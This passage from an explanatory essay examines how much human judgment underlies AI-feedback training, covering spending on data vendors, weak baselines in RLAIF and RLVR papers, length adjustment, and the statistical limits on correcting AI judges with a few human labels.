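The last of these comes closest to having no inherited judgment. One model proposes programs, a computer runs them, and a second model learns to predict the output. The second model's predictions of natural text reserved for testing improve steadily as the researchers use more computing power. But the model learns about patterns, and nothing in its training concerns which of two answers a person would prefer. The papers that do deal with preference all take it from an outside source.

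### Why companies still buy human judgment

In 2024, Dai asked on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, why only Anthropic seemed to use Constitutional AI. He reasoned that if it worked about as well as RLHF, many companies should have been adopting it to save on labour.

One answer in the thread was that they had adopted the idea without the name. Its writer guessed that OpenAI had used something similar, with complicated written instructions, for its reasoning model o1. The writer of another reply called the details of Constitutional AI incidental and described the general idea as automating the data for the later stages of training. That writer still saw a reason to keep people, because Meta's report on Llama 3 suggested that models could produce most of the instruction data but that human preference data was still better, and because the companies selling human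 data were still in business. The writer was unsure how long this would last.

Both halves of that reply have held up well. Lambert now calls RLAIF a default method, and companies still spend heavily on human data.

*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a post on a recruiting company's blog, cites a Time magazine estimate that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on this work. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese laboratories' combined spending with American data-labelling firms.

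The best figures concern Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, summarizes a financial document obtained by The Information. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

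That is some $409 million in 26 weeks. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng. Spread across that many people, the money would average around $525 per person per week. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in an advertisement that one writer in the feature answered, it would buy about 350,000 hours of work a week, equivalent to about 8,700 full-time workers. The true average rate may be quite different, and Mercor has many customers, but this workforce is still far larger than the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT.

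The work has also changed. The writer, who had lost her content marketing job to AI, joined several hundred people who were composing questions for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. With rubrics like these, a judge model can score answers that no human has labeled. The feature reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write such criteria. Lawyers can earn much more than writers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised that rate.

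Companies also pay for training environments, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software where an agent can practise. An environment needs tasks and a verifier, a program or set of rules that determines whether the agent has succeeded. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), describes demand shifting from labels to environments, tasks and verifiers. It quotes prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Some buyers now test whether a purchase improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess, which makes the spending less likely to be mere habit.

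Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs environments, in July 2026. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas. If so, people will stop judging individual attempts there, but someone will still have to decide what counts as a finished task.

### Rising spending and falling labour per unit

None of this spending shows that AI feedback has failed to save labour. Total spending is the product of three quantities:

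spending = pay per hour × human hours per unit of training × units of training

If spending on human work triples while hourly pay doubles and companies do ten times as much training, human hours per unit of training fall to 3/(2 × 10), or 15 per cent, of their former level. Total spending can therefore rise while human work per unit of training falls.

Human hours per unit of training data have probably fallen sharply. Lambert estimates that the Alpaca dataset of 2023 had about 10 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and that the OpenThoughts 3 dataset of 2025 had about 10 billion. A thousandfold increase in two years would be hard to explain if people had written or checked the same share of the text. Both are public datasets made largely by models, so they are weak evidence of what the biggest companies do privately. Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing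 a chatbot's small talk with a proof.

Separating total labour from labour per unit mostly resolves Dai's puzzle. When a judge model makes labels nearly free, companies can train on far more of them, and the parts that still need people become worth more money. A company can easily justify paying a lawyer's hourly rate for a good rubric that will score a million answers. AI feedback has plausibly reduced the human work needed for a given amount of training, but the claim that the industry as a whole now relies less on human work looks false.

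### What companies disclose

Better estimates would need figures from the companies, and few companies publish them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one that a company adequately disclosed. Three of the indicators concern people who produce data:

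- the five largest sources of new human-generated data
- the instructions the developer gave for producing it
- how the workers are paid, where they are, and what protections they have

These indicators belong to a group of 34 about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Companies averaged 9.2 out of 34, their lowest result in the three groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3, and Midjourney and Mistral scored 0. IBM scored all 34, so disclosure is evidently possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

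The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues made many of the indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged, so the drop is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks.

Another indicator covers whether a company names the models that its own model derives from, including any teacher used for distillation. It is one of four indicators in the "model information" category. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in that category. Outsiders can't count all the human judgment these companies' models inherited, even roughly, because they don't know which earlier models to include.

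In the 2024 edition, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. That may be accurate about the work each company added, but it can leave out human judgment inherited from elsewhere. For example, a company that fine-tunes its model entirely on answers from another company's assistant employs no labellers, but its model inherits the preferences of the other company's labellers.

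The index also covers only the five largest sources by volume. A page of principles or a few hundred expert rubrics would be too small to make that list, no matter how many AI labels depended on them.

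## Judgment in building the systems compared against

To show that AI feedback works as well as human feedback, researchers need to compare a system trained with AI feedback against a baseline trained with human feedback. They build both systems or borrow one, and they have usually spent much longer on the AI-feedback system.

Suppose careful tuning adds 6 points to any system, and that without it a new method would score 64 and an old one 63. A tuned version of the new method then beats an untuned version of the old one by 70 to 63. Readers see a lead of 7 points, and 6 of them come from the tuning. The same thing happens if the new system learns from a better teacher, or follows newer instructions that are closer to what the test rewards. Nobody has to cheat. Researchers reuse an old dataset or a published score because rebuilding it is expensive, and whoever made it had a different purpose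 in mind. (Experiments on debate and on weak-to-strong training depend on their baselines in much the same way.)

### Old labels and new instructions in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues compared assistants that learned harmlessness from AI labels with an RLHF baseline that learned it from human labels. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and settings, and workers from one company judged all the assistants.

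The baseline's harmlessness labels, however, came from an earlier project, in which the researchers had simply asked crowdworkers which response was more harmless. "I can't answer that" is harmless, so the labels probably often favoured it, and a preference model trained on them learned to reward evasion. By the time of Constitutional AI, the researchers had decided that evasiveness was a fault. They told the people judging the finished assistants to prefer a more thoughtful and open response over an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. This instruction applied only to the tests, so raters judged the baseline by a rule that had not been used to collect its training labels.

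The old labels came mainly from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while the test ratings came from workers at Surge AI, a data-labelling company.

The AI-feedback assistants had no such mismatch. The researchers wrote the principles while aiming for an assistant that was never evasive. They rewrote the principles to reduce harsh and accusatory answers, not evasive ones, so it would be too strong to say that they fitted the principles to the raters' instruction. But they could revise the principles to match their current aims whenever they disliked the results, which they could not do with the labels.

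The results contain a fairly clear sign that the mismatch mattered. The raters' choices between assistants determined each one's Elo score, a rating also used in chess. The baseline's Elo score for harmlessness fell in the later stages of training. Yet the same baseline became steadily less harmful on a different measure, a model's prediction of how harmful crowdworkers would find a conversation. Bai and colleagues suspect that the baseline was becoming increasingly evasive, which the new instruction penalized. The second measure used only 64 hand-picked prompts and may be poorly calibrated, but it is hard to see why the two measures would move in opposite directions if the instruction had made no difference.

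The mismatch may also have affected the test of 438 response pairs, in which prompted language models came close to preference models trained on human labels. The researchers wrote 217 of the pairs for the new paper, and in some of these the evasive response counts as worse. A preference model trained on the old labels would tend to get those pairs wrong.

The baseline also started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, whereas the AI-feedback assistants started from a model already fine-tuned on revised, less harmful responses. This head start can't explain the whole result, since raters found that fine-tuned model more harmful than the finished baseline.

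The comparison thus changed the source of the feedback and the specification at the same time. Separating them would take four assistants:

| | Old instruction: choose the more harmless response | New instruction: also prefer responses that engage over evasive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | the RLHF baseline | not trained |
| AI labels | not trained | roughly, the Constitutional AI assistant |

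All four should start from the same model and learn from the same response pairs, and the same raters should judge them under the new instruction. Write H for the score of an assistant trained on human labels and A for one trained on AI labels. Then

A(new) − H(old) = [A(new) − H(new)] + [H(new) − H(old)]

The first bracket is the effect of replacing people with a judge model, and the second is the effect of changing the instruction. The published comparison gives only their sum. If people following the new instruction would have produced labels as good as the judge model's, the first bracket is zero and the entire lead comes from the instruction. People could also be bad at applying the new instruction, in which case most of the lead comes from using the judge model.

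The missing AI cell would have been easy to fill, because a judge model can relabel every pair using a plainer principle. Filling the missing human cell would be expensive, since someone would have to pay crowdworkers to go through the old pairs again.

That expense supports a good reply. Bai and colleagues justify their method partly by saying that developers can change the objective without collecting new human labels. For a team that has just changed its mind about evasiveness and has only outdated labels, the published comparison is the right one. On this view, the changed specification is a benefit of the method, and researchers shouldn't control for it.

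The reply works for the claim that AI feedback adapts faster, but not for the claim that a model judges harm as well as people do when both have the same instructions. The paper's introduction says only that crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones trained with "previously collected" labels. Its list of contributions goes further and describes performance "equaling or exceeding" what human feedback on harmlessness achieves. To support that in general, somebody would need to compare the new assistant with one trained on harmlessness labels from people given the same instructions as the model.

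### A weak teacher and a strong critic

A baseline can also fall behind because it learned from a weaker model. By early 2024, many open-source developers were training assistants by fine-tuning a pretrained model on answers from GPT-3.5, then training it further on preference labels from GPT-4, a much stronger model. The assistant usually improved a lot in the second step, and the improvement was credited to AI feedback, but this was also the first step in which the assistant learned from GPT-4.

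Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the baseline learns from GPT-4 too. They used about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, which comes with answers by GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same instructions. In their terms, a teacher writes answers for the model to imitate, and a critic chooses between two answers. Their version of RLAIF went as follows:

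1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the teacher's answers to 10 per cent of the instructions. (With Llama 7B, one of the models they tried, using all the instructions had helped very little more.)
2. For the other 90 per cent, pair the teacher's answer with one by the fine-tuned model, and have the critic, GPT-4 or Claude, pick the better of the two.
3. Train the model on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference labels without a separate reward model.

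The alternative was plain supervised fine-tuning on answers to all the instructions. The critic scored each finished model by comparing that model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The same model with the same prompt was therefore both the critic in training and the judge in the test, which ought to favour RLAIF.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, RLAIF did much better than fine-tuning, often by more than 10 points in win rate. Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned the same pretrained models on the critic's own answers, without preference labels, and this matched or beat RLAIF for every model they tried. When GPT-4 was both the teacher and the critic, the preference labels added little or nothing to fine-tuning alone, and a similar test with Claude gave the same result.

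Much of the improvement that developers credited to AI feedback came from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. A good deal of human judgment went into both models, but only one side of the original comparison benefited from GPT-4. Neither side used new human labels, so counting labels wouldn't have revealed the difference.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. If the student imitates the teacher, it ends up near the 80th. If it only learns which of its own answers are better, it improves but rarely produces a very good answer to reinforce. The toy problem simplifies the experiments, in which one answer in each pair came from the teacher.

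Their own comparison wasn't perfectly even either. They tried three learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and reported the best result, but used one fixed learning rate for DPO with every model, so the baseline, unusually, got more tuning than the newer method. This may explain some of the cases where fine-tuning came out slightly ahead, but it probably doesn't explain why a gap of more than 10 points disappeared.

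The size of the gains also depended on the pretrained model. With GPT-4 as the critic, RLAIF helped Llama 7B far less than the other models. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, a stronger model of the same size. Llama's win rate was 45.0 per cent with its own data and 47.6 per cent with Mistral's data. Mistral's win rate was 71.1 per cent with its own data and 68.5 per cent with Llama's data. Changing the model shifted the win rate by more than 20 points, while changing the data shifted it by less than 3. A researcher who tested only Llama 7B would have formed a low opinion of AI feedback.

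They warn readers against extending the result to RLHF, where other researchers have found clear gains over supervised fine-tuning. People find it tiring to write detailed, well-informed answers to thousands of questions, and may prefer longer answers than they are willing to write. Their choices between answers can therefore teach a model something that their writing can't. For a model, writing an answer may even take less compute than comparing two, because a comparison involves reading more text.

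They also don't conclude that AI feedback is useless. It can work even without a stronger critic, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment on helpful dialogue.

### Reinforcement learning with one label, or none

The simplest baseline is the model before training. In 2025, several widely discussed papers seem to have gotten this baseline wrong, even though everyone can run it and mistakes look unlikely.

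These papers are about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's final answer against an answer key. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that rewarding the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. If random rewards do nearly as well as correct ones, the labels hardly seem to matter.

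In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven such papers, three of which rewarded a model for its own confidence. They found that most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developers or independent testers had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. They blame ordinary settings, such as the answer format, the program that extracts answers, the length limit, and the temperature (which controls how random a model's choices are).

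Many of their corrected scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models with the same software and with settings tuned for each. The table shows those scores beside the published ones for MATH-500.

| Training | Model | Baseline in the paper | Baseline in the standardized test | After training, in the paper | Gain over the paper's baseline | Gain over the standardized baseline |
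|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem | 1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| One problem | 7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| Random rewards | 7B | about 49 | 64.3 | about 70 | 21.4 | about 6 |

The last column is a rough estimate because it is the difference between two scores measured in different ways. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't retest the trained models, most of which weren't available. If better settings would also have added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the original gains would be correct.

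That seems unlikely. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other teams had trained from the 7B model with reinforcement learning. These scored between 76.5 and 79.4, about what Wang and colleagues reported for theirs. Good settings apparently help untrained models much more than trained ones. *Absolute Zero* also gives some support for the 64.3, reporting 64.8 for the same untrained model. The baseline for the 1.5B model is less reliable, since it varied by about 5.5 points between runs. The two critiques are not fully independent, because Prabhu worked on both.

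A low baseline doesn't damage every claim equally. Suppose a method that uses few labels scores N, the same training with all the labels scores F, and the untrained model scores B. The share of the benefit that survives without the labels is

(N − B) / (F − B)

For random rewards, N is well below F, so the share depends heavily on B. The share is about 74 per cent with the paper's baseline but roughly 44 per cent with the standardized one, so correct answers matter much more than they first seemed to.

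Wang and colleagues got 73.6 per cent after training on one problem and 73.6 per cent after training on 1,209, so N and F are equal. The share is therefore 100 per cent whatever the baseline, and their main claim, that training on one problem can work as well as training on 1,209, still holds after the correction. The correction does shrink the gain over the baseline in both cases.

Wang and colleagues investigated this in an appendix. The standard prompt asks for the final answer in a box, but at first only 60 per cent of the 1.5B model's responses had one. They tried rewarding the model for any answer the program could read, right or wrong, and this alone raised its accuracy to about 65 per cent. Rewarding correct answers to the single problem raised it to 72.8 per cent, so rewarding correctness added about 7 points.

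When a second model graded the responses without regard to format, the untrained model's score hardly changed, from 36.0 to 35.8. So the grading program wasn't simply missing right answers that lacked a box, and the prompt seems to have led the untrained model to give worse answers.

They also put the one problem into the prompt with a worked solution, and did no training at all. The 1.5B model then scored 59.0 and the 7B model 75.4, only 4 points below the version trained on that problem. A researcher who used this prompt as the baseline would have reported a gain of 4 points for the 7B model instead of 28. But not every example works this well. The first of the official examples published with the model left the 1.5B model at 34.6, slightly below its score with no example. (The researchers found their good problem by first training on all 1,209, although nearly any of the problems they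 tried gave a gain of 30 points or more in training.)

This makes "the untrained model" a less definite baseline than it sounds. The 7B model's score before training ranged from about 49 to 75, depending on the prompt and settings. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. They admit that it isn't fully fair to compare a model that sees examples with one that doesn't. Still, anyone deciding whether to pay for the training would want to know what a better prompt can do without it.

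Small tests make the problem worse. AIME 2024, a popular benchmark, has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small tests varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. They also retested nine reinforcement-learning variants of one small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and only one, DeepScaleR, showed a solid improvement across benchmarks.

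Models that hadn't learned from a stronger one in this way did improve. The best of the three versions trained from the 7B model scored 79.4 on MATH-500, up from 64.3 before training. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9, which makes it a harder baseline than the starting model. It also inherits much more human judgment, so it is a better baseline for a developer choosing a model than for a researcher asking what can be done without labels.

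### What random rewards teach

Even a gain of 6 points from random rewards needs explaining. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe three rival explanations in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The first is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies what the model already tends to do, and Qwen's mathematical models tend to reason by writing code, which helps. The second is that Qwen had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The third is that the gain depends on how strong the model is to begin with, and some models outside the Qwen family benefit too.

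Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, and papers from 2026 still disagree. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random rewards as a way to test what a model can already do. In one experiment, its researchers trained OLMo-2, a non-Qwen model, on strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem. The outcomes differed sharply even though the rewards were random in both cases, so the instruction alone affected what the model learned. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results in this area to how well a model already suits the task.

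On all these accounts, much of the benefit comes from the model and not from the rewards. A method that trains without labels should therefore have to beat random rewards as well as the untrained model. Gupta and Joshi recommend this, and they also recommend adding a baseline that rewards only the format and testing on more than one family of models. Testing on more families would change the most, because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model use Qwen.

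### A bug that weakened only the baselines

Some baselines are too weak by accident. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that blend supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into a single stage. Several papers had reported that blending beat the usual order, in which fine-tuning comes first. These methods don't claim to save labels, but comparisons used to support that claim could have the same problem.

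The fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. To save memory, such programs split each batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up the corrections from all of them before changing the model. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed used only the corrections from the first piece. The blended methods ran on different software, so the bug weakened only the baselines. This bug and a smaller one in another program lowered the fine-tuned model's average score from 54.0 to 48.3.

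With both bugs fixed, the usual order averaged 57.0 on six mathematical benchmarks, while the best of five blended methods averaged 53.2. That blended method still led on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9.

The method's own baseline had a different problem, because it was fine-tuned with a learning rate a tenth of the one other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues used the usual settings, the method's lead over plain fine-tuning shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

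They retrained only two of the five blended methods, once each, and took the other scores from the published papers. They point out that blending might still help after proper fine-tuning, which none of the papers had tried. The main bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and stayed until they reported it, so supervised baselines that other researchers trained during that time with the same option may also be too weak.

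## Judgment in deciding what counts as success

Even with a fair baseline, somebody has to decide what makes one system better than another. Lee and colleagues trained their RLAIF models on a judge model's labels but asked people to assess the results. Three people rated each of about 2,000 instances, which consisted of a prompt and around three responses from different models. That makes about 6,000 assessments, or 18,000 if each response is counted separately. A developer who wanted equally good evidence on a new task would need about as many human ratings, even if none were used for training.

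The ratings answer a question that the researchers had to define. For summarization, they made these choices:

| Choice | What Lee and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Test questions | Reddit posts kept out of training |
| Instructions to raters | rank the summaries by quality, without ties |
| Comparison model | mainly the fine-tuned baseline |
| Metric | win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins |
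| Judge | people, three for each instance |

The choice of comparison has the most visible effect on the headline win rate. Raters preferred the same RLAIF model's summaries to the RLHF model's 50 per cent of the time, to the baseline's 71 per cent of the time, and to the dataset's human-written summaries 79 per cent of the time.

For harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues dropped the win rate and had raters mark each response as harmless or harmful. Many responses were equally safe, so a forced ranking would have depended on something other than safety. But a mildly rude reply and a dangerous one count the same under this metric if raters mark both as harmful.

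A single ranking for "quality" can also hide faults that cancel out. When the researchers read the summaries themselves, they noticed that the RLHF summaries sometimes contained invented details, such as the age of a post's author, and that the RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent. They asked raters to score 70 examples separately for accuracy, coverage and coherence and found no significant difference, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

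The instructions given to raters matter as much as the metric, as the new rule about evasive answers in Constitutional AI showed, and so does the choice of raters. Lee and colleagues' raters agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on the decisions of European executives, warns that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It also notes that adding newer models is impractical once the original experts are unavailable, because that would mean repeating the whole study.

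### Adjusting for length

People often prefer longer answers, and reinforcement learning had made the models wordier. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the baseline. To estimate what raters would have preferred at equal length, Lee and colleagues fitted this curve to the ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b · (length of A / length of B))

The ratings determine a and b. Setting the ratio of lengths to 1 gives σ(a + b), the length-adjusted win rate.

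| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Summaries: RLAIF with a small judge over baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: small judge scoring directly, over baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF over baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF over baseline | 64% | 61% |

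When summaries are compared at equal length, RLAIF's lead over an even split falls from 21 points to 9. RLHF loses just as much, so the paper's main claim, that the two methods are about equally good, doesn't depend on the length adjustment. The value of a large judge model does seem to depend on it, because the large judge's 3-point advantage over the small one disappears. That advantage wasn't statistically significant even before the adjustment.

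Whether 71 or 59 is the better number depends on why raters liked the longer summaries. Adjusting for length removes a bias if raters mistook length for effort, but it removes a real merit if the longer summaries covered more of the post. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found both cases when correcting judge models for length. The correction helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction made it harder to pick out the best ones.

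Lee and colleagues call their method imperfect and think it would be more principled to train all the models to write summaries of similar length. That would solve the statistical problem, but someone would still have to choose the length.

### Checking a judge model with a few human labels

Few developers can collect 18,000 human ratings for every new version of a model, so many use a judge model for testing as well. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how judges' verdicts came to be used to compare models, provide rewards in reinforcement learning and filter training data. A judge's quirks can therefore influence a model during training and then raise its score in the test.

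According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb, such as averaging over several prompts. But in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o mini reversed 8 per cent of its own verdicts with its randomness setting at 1.

A small human-labelled sample can correct a judge without anyone having to work out what its biases are. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a method for this called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of items, N, and people score a small random sample, n, which the judge scores too. The estimate of the true average is

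(1/N) · Σ jᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ − jᵢ)

where j is the judge's score and h the human one. The first sum runs over the many items and the second over the few.

Suppose a judge approves 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 others, people approve 66 per cent and the judge approves 78 per cent. People's approval rate on the sample is 12 points lower than the judge's, so the estimated human approval rate is 80 − 12 = 68 per cent. The human sample alone would have given 66 per cent. The estimate is 2 points higher because the judge approved a smaller share of the sample than of the other answers, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly worse than average.

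A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The remedy is to give the judge a weight, λ:

human average on the few + λ · (judge's average on the many − judge's average on the few)

With λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If N is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [Var(h) − 2λ · Cov(h, j) + λ² · Var(j)]

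The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(h, j) / Var(j). The minimum is (1 − ρ²) · Var(h) / n, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Without a judge the variance would be Var(h) / n, so each human label used with the judge counts for as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without it.

| Correlation ρ | Each human label counts for | 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
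| 0.5 | 1.3 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,053 |

These figures already assume that the judge is run on an unlimited number of items, so only a better judge or more human labels can improve them.

Papers usually report how often a judge agrees with people, which is not the same as correlation. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and a judge approves 90 per cent of its answers at random. The judge is right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, and its approval rate equals the model's accuracy, but its verdicts have zero correlation with the truth, so using it does not reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of agreement from 50 per cent to just under 100.

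If people and the judge each pick either system half the time, the correlation between their choices is twice their agreement rate minus 1. Lee and colleagues' best summarization prompt had 78 per cent agreement, which would give a correlation of 0.56 and make each human label count for about 1.5 labels. A correlation of 0.9 would need 95 per cent agreement.

That is impossible if each rater is right only about 85 per cent of the time, as agreement between labellers suggests. Even a perfect judge would then match a single rater's label only 85 per cent of the time. Its correlation with those labels would be 0.7, so it would only double the labels' value.

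The correction also requires reference labels that come from humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 directories of code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model.

### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

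Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. They consider scores with two values, such as right and wrong, and assume that the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. For example, the judge might be correct about 88 per cent of a model's answers when 90 per cent of those answers are right. ρ² then can't exceed 0.5, so no unbiased method in which humans label a random sample of answers can make those labels count for more than twice their number.

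For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge misjudges 100. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If the model and judge both improve and keep equal error rates, the value of each label gets closer to 2 but never passes it.

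Measuring a score of 90 per cent with a standard error of 1 point takes 900 human labels. An AI judge that is no better than the model it evaluates could reduce that to 450 at best. This is a useful reduction, but the developer would still have to recruit people to label hundreds of answers.

Using such a judge without correction can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose several models take a yes-or-no test with the judge's answers as the key, and each gets right everything the judge does and more. Each additional right answer loses a model a point, so the best model comes last. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for the ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama was right 79 per cent of the time, and the resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

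They also calculated the best possible saving on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two, and often well below on MMLU, except when the strongest judges scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead increased the saving somewhat. The models are from 2024 and earlier, but the limit is a theorem that doesn't depend on them.

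The assumption fails when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, noticing that a reply gives away a password may be easier than writing a good reply. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. The assumption may also fail when developers have enough data to train a specialized judge, or when they want to test a cheap model that is weaker than the judge. Much work on scalable oversight depends on the hope that checking is easier than doing, and where that is true, this result is no obstacle.

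The theorem also applies to people. If crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they are rating, their labels can at most double the value of experts' labels. Hiring more crowdworkers wouldn't help unless it made the majority more accurate.

### How often the choice of judge changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how using a language model's labels affects researchers' conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and formed 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis statistically on human labels, then again on labels from 18 language models with at least five prompts per task. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model or prompt leads to a different answer,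 whether or not anyone intended it.

They gave hypotheses with and without a real difference equal weight when calculating the risk of a wrong conclusion. That risk was 50 per cent for the smallest models and 31 per cent for the best, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26 per cent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed its direction in another 4 per cent.

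Accurate labels didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93 per cent for labelling and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even a few mistakes can create or hide a difference between two groups if they fall more heavily on one of them. The danger was greatest for borderline results. When the result from human labels fell just short of significance, the models' labels produced a false positive nearly 70 per cent of the time.

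A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and for 70 per cent when only the seven best models were used. A study that carefully reported only the combination that worked would look honest, so Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

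Tests of AI assistants have the same structure as these hypotheses. A judge model labels two groups of outputs, the new system's and the baseline's, and the researcher asks whether one group does better. The error rates may not carry over, because the tasks are different and the models are now old. But competing methods often differ only slightly, and the choice of judge matters most when differences are small.

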